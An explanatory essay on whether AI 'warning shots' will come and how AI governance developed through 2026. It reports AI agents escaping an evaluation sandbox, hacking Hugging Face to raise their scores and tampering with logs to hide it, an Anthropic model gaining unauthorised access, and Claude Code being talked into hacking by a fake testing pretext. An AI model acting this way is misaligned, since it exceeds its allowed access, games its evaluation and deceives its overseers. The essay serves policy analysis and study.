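AI companies run huge numbers of copies of their models for very different users, so most faults have many chances to appear in a minor form. A model that would deceive people about something important will probably also deceive someone about something trivial.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more specific reasons why a warning might come. A model that expects its developer to change its goals might try to seize computing power before it is strong enough to succeed. Models also have "jagged" abilities, excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model could overestimate itself and fail. If AI improves slowly, people may see weak versions of a dangerous ability for some time before a strong version appears.

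These are good reasons to expect failed attempts by rash or confused systems. But a patient system might give no sign until it was likely to succeed. Companies also train their models not to misbehave, and if this mostly removes the failures that people notice, the failures that remain could be rarer and worse.

### Why there might be no fire alarm

The best-known case against expecting a clear signal is "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. It describes a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people need a fire alarm even when they can see smoke, because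 the alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave.

Yudkowsky thought nothing would warn people that AGI was close, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough can think it is far away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and three years later he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to keep finding reasons to call AGI distant until it was very close.

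Events have partly contradicted him. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July call by AI company employees for tools to slow development, warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fire alarm does much the same, so people can apparently make one themselves, although the signatories could not say how much time was left.

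In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had given a more basic reason for not relying on experience. People usually deal with a new danger by trial and error, seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. This can't work for a terminal catastrophe, because nobody gets a second try. Lesser disasters could still come first, but people could learn from them how to prevent the terminal one only if the disasters were similar to it.

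Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that AI would give a warning in time, or that people would understand it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and the survivors may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

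Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees that there may be no fire alarm, and that the world could respond badly even if everyone accepted the danger. But he expects AI to transform the economy over several years before any system could overpower humanity, which would give researchers weaker systems to study. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having to get alignment right on the first try that matters with being unable to learn anything from earlier failures.

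The record up to the end of 2026 fits Christiano's view better, because weak systems have cheated, lied and escaped from tests in ways that people could study. This evidence doesn't settle whether a far stronger system would fail in the same ways.

### How much time would a warning leave?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that lesser AI disasters happen at random at an average rate of *a* per year, and that a terminal disaster happens at rate *b*. After the first lesser disaster, society starts a response that takes *T* years to remove the danger. For this to work, the lesser disaster has to come first. The chance of that is *a*/(*a* + *b*), its share of the combined rate. Society then has to get through *T* years without a terminal disaster. The chance of getting through a very short time *d* is about 1 −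 *bd*, and multiplying the chances for all the short periods in *T* years gives e^(−*bT*). Because the rates are constant, this chance is the same whenever the first warning comes, so one can multiply the two probabilities:

P = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × e^(−*bT*)

Suppose lesser disasters happen every five years on average (*a* = 0.2), the rate of terminal disasters is one in twenty years (*b* = 0.05), and the response takes three years. The lesser disaster comes first with probability 0.8, and society gets through the next three years with probability 0.86, so P is about 0.69. If a terminal disaster is as likely as a lesser one (*b* = 0.2), the two probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.55, and P is about 0.27.

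The response to a warning may also be inadequate. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being adequate, the results halve, to 0.34 and 0.14. This assumes that society responds only to the first warning. If each lesser disaster instead gives society a fresh 50 per cent chance of starting an adequate response, useful warnings arrive at half the rate, and the results are 0.57 and 0.18. So it can matter a lot whether people who ignore one warning will still listen to the next, or have got used to warnings.

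The danger would probably grow as AI became more capable. Suppose *b* starts at 0.05 and doubles every two years, while *a* stays at 0.2. The simple formula no longer works, because a later warning now leaves less chance of getting through the next three years. Adding up the chances for every possible date of the first warning gives about 0.32, less than half the original 0.69. If lesser disasters become more frequent at the same pace, the result is about 0.45, because the first warning tends to come sooner.

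A faster response helps most when the danger is growing, as the table shows for *a* = 0.2.

| Rate of terminal disasters per year | Chance of enough time if the response takes three years | If it takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Constant at 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Starts at 0.05 and doubles every two years | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Three years is not a pessimistic assumption for a legal response. Congress passed the drug law of 1938 within about eight months of the poisonings, but only because it had already been working on a bill for years. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect more than ten years after Chernobyl.

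The model leaves out the possibility that people act without a warning, which would improve the odds. It also assumes that a terminal disaster will eventually happen unless society responds, which many experts reject.

### What makes a warning clear?

People can see the same event and disagree about whether it was a warning or a minor bug that is easy to fix. The writer Gwern Branwen calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" in a remark quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

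Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US and wrote that essay, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore thinks people will recognise a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean.

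*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sets out conditions for a successful warning. The event has to come early enough, be sudden and unexpected, and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. The last two conditions are the hardest to meet in a pandemic. Scientists still don't know how COVID-19 began, and a virus designed with AI might carry no trace of the AI's help. An AI company might find the attacker's questions if it had kept records of them, but a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models. Governments would also want AI to help fight the disease, so the pandemic could speed up AI development.

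How strong an impression an incident makes depends more on disruption to everyday life than on technical damage. The post compares a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security community remember it. The Colonial Pipeline attack reached only billing systems, but the company shut down its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol.

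Harm that builds up gradually may give people no clear moment to react. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests rules for raising an international alarm against ten real incidents. In one, OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for a mental health crisis. This case qualifies for escalation under the proposed rules, although no single event triggered it.

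Even people who agree on what caused a warning shot may decide to race faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot alone would do little to slow a race. In a simplified example, two companies compete for a prize worth 10, and whichever wins has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each of them 100. The winner can expect 10 − 10 = 0 and the loser −10, so winning is worth 10 more than losing. If a warning convinces both companies that the disaster would cost 300, the winner can expect −20 and the loser −30, so winning is still worth 10 more. If one company thinks its own chance of causing the disaster is only 5 per cent, while its rival's is still 10 per cent, the warning gives it more reason to race, because its advantage from winning rises from 15 to 25.

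The warning does make an agreement more attractive, because two companies that both stop can expect 0 instead of −20 or −30. So it could still help if somebody can arrange and enforce a joint halt. The paper likewise concludes that a warning would work only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making companies liable for the harm.

Finally, engineers must be able to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesign the cabin. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

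### A chatbot and a hacking campaign

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI answered in court that he had misused the product. It introduced parental controls in September, and in October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

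The response was fast because people could picture the victim, parents could testify, and the remedy cost companies little. It was also narrow, since the law protects vulnerable users but does not address whether companies can control much more capable models. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people will respond to the weak system that did the harm.

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic was confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They had told Claude that it was testing a company's defences, and it did most of the hacking itself. A few of the attacks succeeded. When Anthropic published its findings that November, it asked why anyone should go on developing such models. Its answer, quoted in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, was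 that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

That is a reasonable argument, but it turns a warning about AI into a reason for more AI. The reaction also showed how a warning can fail because of who gives it. Senator Chris Murphy said AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulation to favour their own companies were manipulating Murphy. A House committee held a hearing in December, but Congress passed no new limits on AI agents. The hackers' apparent link to China also gave politicians someone other than the developers to blame.

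### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) explains that the models ran in an isolated environment whose only connection was to an internal service for downloading approved software. They found an unknown flaw in this service, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and eventually reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have something useful for the evaluation, so they hacked into the company and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible.

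More details came out at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. They also spent days trying to hide how they had cheated, partly by interfering with logs.

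Experts disagreed about what the intrusion meant. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." But the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward had said in July that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at its task (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the test environment had never been properly sealed. All three could be right, but they point to different remedies. Better isolation would address Khlaaf's concern, but it would not explain why the agents hid what they were doing.

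The people closest to the models were also getting used to such events. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the intrusion looked like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it for a while. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access, which the company realised only after the model emailed a researcher eating lunch in a park. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs from two months before the intrusion. OpenAI admitted that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

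OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily, and the public might otherwise never have heard of it. California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because the most useful warnings come from incidents that do little harm.

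The first political response came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). But when senators from both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill in September, their main motive was reportedly Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The heads of several leading companies also called for a slowdown only after Coxon resigned (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

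So a resignation seems to have moved some politicians and executives more than the intrusion did. This supports Elmore's view that people need someone to explain what an event means. It is also evidence that governance doesn't have to wait for a disaster, because nobody gets hurt when a researcher resigns. But the intrusion had probably made people more willing to listen to Coxon, so the two effects are hard to separate.

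The results were mixed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and that top AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. It also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and Congress was still considering three serious bills.

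Fear of losing a race with China was one obstacle. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for damage their agents cause, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

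Investigators learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down as they work, so future incidents may be harder to understand if that reasoning becomes harder to read. When Gallego asked how long it would be before people could no longer clearly interpret how AI systems communicate, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully follow.

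### What the public made of it

Several American polls followed the intrusion and Coxon's resignation.

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of those polled were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- An AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.
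- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls show that people were worried, but not how much the July intrusion contributed, because none of them compared the same people's answers before and after it. Many Americans already wanted a slowdown in 2023, when 72 per cent of respondents to a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, preferred to slow AI development. That poll asked a different question from the later ones, so the figures don't show whether concern rose or fell. But a lack of public concern was not the main obstacle to action before 2026.

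The issue may now matter more to voters than it did. In an exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily with them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But their concern may have more to do with jobs and electricity bills than with loss of control. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so many of them might blame the user for the next disaster even if the underlying problem was the model.

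### Is it wrong to hope for a warning?

*Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, reports that many people have told its writer they hope for a damaging AI incident, because they think governments won't act without one. The writer calls this grim and thinks no such incident is needed, because politicians could often wait for a disaster when their own lives were not at stake, but a superintelligence could kill them too. One commenter replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and rarely change in response to abstract predictions, but thought a vivid, realistic story might work as well as a real disaster.

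Causing a small disaster to prevent a larger one would be wrong on almost any moral view, because it would sacrifice people who never agreed to the risk. It would probably also fail, because the disaster might not stay small, and if the truth came out, the public would blame the saboteur and distrust everyone who had warned about AI. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw and kept quiet to teach the public a lesson would be open to much the same criticism. Researchers can demonstrate a danger without harming anyone, for example by showing in a sealed laboratory that a model will lie to avoid being shut down.

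Welcoming a disaster that one did nothing to cause is less serious, and part of the attitude is defensible. Someone can consistently believe that a disaster with a thousand victims would be better than human extinction, and that no disaster would be better still. People can also reasonably be relieved that the intrusion at Hugging Face exposed a problem while doing little harm. But Elmore objects that hoping for disasters is callous and distracts people from preventing them. People who count on a disaster to change minds may also stop trying to persuade anyone in the meantime. A commenter on her essay suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", times when politicians and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Coxon's resignation drew such attention without a disaster.

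People can prepare for an AI disaster without wanting one, but they should commit to being honest about its cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that for a warning to work, people must believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did. That may be true, but campaigners who took advantage of a false belief would be misleading the public. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq as a precedent for politicians using a disaster to do what they already wanted to do. They are right that a ban on superintelligence could come about this way, but a ban that depended on a false story about a disaster might not last once people learned the truth.

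Some of the practical work has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has proposed a framework for tracking signs of loss of control and reporting them to policymakers (*Q&A*, 2026). China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and a national standards committee has adapted the country's usual four phases of emergency response (prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery) to AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments need to settle well in advance who will act in an AI crisis, and with what authority, money and expertise. It found no existing guide that systematically matches a wide range of possible AI crises with the capabilities a government would need for each.

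## What has AI governance done without a catastrophe?

By December 2026 the European Union, China and California had binding rules in force for AI developers, although no AI system had caused a disaster with mass casualties. This is evidence against the view that AI governance must wait for a disaster. It is much less certain that those rules would stop a dangerous model.

| Measure | What it requires | In force in December 2026? | What prompted it |
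|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers document their models. Those with the most powerful ones also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. | Yes, since August 2025 | The release of ChatGPT while the law was still a draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring or policing check it for faults and keep records. | No, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Older worries about safety and discrimination |
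| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. | Yes, since January 2026 | Expert warnings, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | No, it starts in January 2027 | Expert warnings |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies test and register services before offering them to the public. | Yes, since August 2023 | ChatGPT, and the government's wish to control information |
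| White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors and tighten internal controls. | Signed, but not binding | A summer of AI incidents and employees' warnings |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Developers submit to outside evaluation, and the government can block dangerous models. | No | FRONTIER began before the Hugging Face intrusion. The other two came after it. |

### Europe's rules for models and for uses

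The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. The first draft was mainly a list of risky uses. ChatGPT has no single use, so after its release lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models.

Under that chapter, every developer that offers such a model in Europe must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can do, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a developer to withdraw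 a model from the market.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and European firms had complained about the cost. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, starting on 2 December 2026. At the start of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had filled the social network X with such pictures. Lawmakers thus moved quickly against a harm that was already visible while delaying precautions against possible ones.

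### California and New York

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep a way to shut down their largest models and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. He asked a group of experts for advice and, a year after the veto, signed the milder SB 53. It places the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

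New York also weakened its bill. The RAISE Act, as lawmakers passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn it into another SB 53. She largely succeeded. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers have since gone a little further. Their SB 315 has auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

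### China tests services before release

China regulates the release of chatbots more strictly than California does. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under the national standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of ordinary ones. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

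The subjects China forbids include violence and discrimination, but also challenges to the political system, and the government was plainly worried about losing control of information. China shows that a government can make companies test models before release, without a disaster, if it is frightened enough of something. But its generative AI rules don't cover systems that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

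### Promises in Washington

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how a proposal in Congress to stop states from passing such laws collapsed in July 2025, less than a day after two Republican senators announced a deal on it.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give security agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. Companies may still find it hard to refuse. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill that requires approval before release as effectively a formal version of what the administration already did.

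The September accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On 3 December the companies and the White House set the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Few laws would have produced deadlines within about two months, though a company would not break the law by missing one of these.

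### Three bills and a leaked draft

Congress had many AI proposals but passed none of them. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks had also stalled by the end of September.

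The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo assessment by independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes that it doesn't prescribe a single testing method. Verifiers could compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate.

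The standard in the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more lenient than it sounds. A developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. A nuclear regulator would not license a reactor on those terms. The test also depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows how to estimate.

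Two stronger proposals joined it in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Hashim and colleagues think its most important feature is that officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be August 2028 if Congress passed it in February 2027.

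Anthropic had circulated a much weaker draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but wouldn't be required to weigh the harm of leaving it unblocked. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

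The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that this wording was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and criticises a statement in which Cimino said the draft left out some things the company would like in law, partly because they were too new to have legal wording. Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than FRONTIER's.

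The court also has some merit, since Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gives it reason to want a judge who can check an angry official. But a court that considers the case from scratch, without deferring to officials or evaluators, is a slow way to stop a model that could kill people within days.

### What the new Congress could pass

The November elections gave the Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects AI to top the agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the investigations lawmakers have promised.

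In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that a bill stronger than the July version of FRONTIER will pass in the first few months of 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need five Republican votes there. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill, but if he vetoed it, the Democrats would need 12 Republican votes in the Senate and 34 in the House to override him.

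The majority may also be divided. Irwin, Hashim and Ford note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that many different types of Democrat won. Legum reports in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?* (2026) that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned on halting the release of more advanced models until federal rules exist. Representative Lori Trahan, FRONTIER's leading Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

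### Summits, thresholds and broken promises

International meetings have produced declarations but no binding limits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. India hosted the next meeting in 2026 as an "impact" summit, where safety was one subject among many.

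The Seoul promise followed a practice that Anthropic had started in 2023. In a safety framework, a company lists dangerous abilities and what it will do if a model acquires one. For example, if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might guard the weights more closely and block more questions. In May 2025, before anyone was hurt, Anthropic took on the burden of applying such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

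But companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would not help if less careful developers carried on. Companies have also failed to keep smaller promises. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, the publication Transformer called this a broken promise.

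The law firm WilmerHale now advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these commitments are consistent with what the companies tell Congress and regulators. This advice could lead companies to make more honest commitments, or to make fewer of them.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information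 and ask for delays.

METR's first big finding came within weeks, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Irwin and colleagues report that AI's help with the company's own research was a large part of the reason. An outsider could hardly have learned this from a published safety framework. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's. Unlike bank examiners, METR also has no regulator behind it and can only publish its findings.

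### Rules or paperwork?

One reading of this record is that societies can act before a disaster and already have. Europe and China can keep a model off the market. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety rules. Outside evaluators work in two of the leading companies. The practical claim is false if it means that nothing can be done until many people die.

On the other reading, most of these measures only make companies describe what they do, and competition weakens anything stronger. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models, Europe postponed its high-risk duties, and Anthropic gave up its strongest promise because of its rivals. The Irish Times column that reported Niall Ferguson's two arms races concluded that governments should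 certainly try to regulate AI and will probably fail.

This second reading fits American law well but European law less well, since the Commission's power to withdraw a model goes beyond requiring paperwork. It leaves open how large a shock stronger limits would need. In June 2026, the most serious bill in Congress would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, and one would let officials limit how fast AI improves. Between those dates there was an intrusion that killed nobody, a researcher's resignation and an election. This is good evidence that alarm can strengthen proposals without a catastrophe, but not yet that it can get them passed.

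### The case against early rules

Some people think governments have already done too much. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the investors and executives who fund the industry's campaign groups believe that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation protects established firms and helps China. The laws described here mostly exempt small developers, so the claim that they protect established firms is weak. FRONTIER's duties, for example, start at $1 billion of spending on AI over three years.

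A better argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would help. A rule written too early locks in a guess about the danger, and the harm it does is hard to see. If it stops a medical treatment from being developed, patients won't know what they lost. The AI Act, for example, was drafted around a list of uses, and then a product appeared that fitted none of them. FRONTIER could repeat the mistake with compute. Its July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, dangerous models could fall below the threshold while the law still burdens large, harmless ones.

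People can make this argument and still think AI is important. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called Trump's June order a mistake because it prepares the way for licensing and because the administration was classifying the details. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that superintelligence within 20 years is at least 80 per cent likely. Someone who expects AI to become that powerful has good reason to worry about a government deciding in secret who may use it.

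The argument is strong against licences and detailed technical standards but weak against duties to report incidents and admit investigators, because these duties produce the knowledge that later rules need. Legislators who waited for a disaster would still have to guess, and they would have less time to do it.

LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, reaches a similar conclusion, which it calls "radical optionality". It wants governments to avoid overregulation for now, while quickly building the institutions, information sources and legal powers they would need to respond well later.

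### Getting ready for a disaster

Incident reporting is the least demanding of these preparations. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules as well after the Hugging Face intrusion.

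Someone also has to investigate AI accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. AI has no such body. The closest equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated major hacks from 2022, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. An AI board would need members whom a new administration could not dismiss at will, and the right to see a developer's logs before anyone deletes them.

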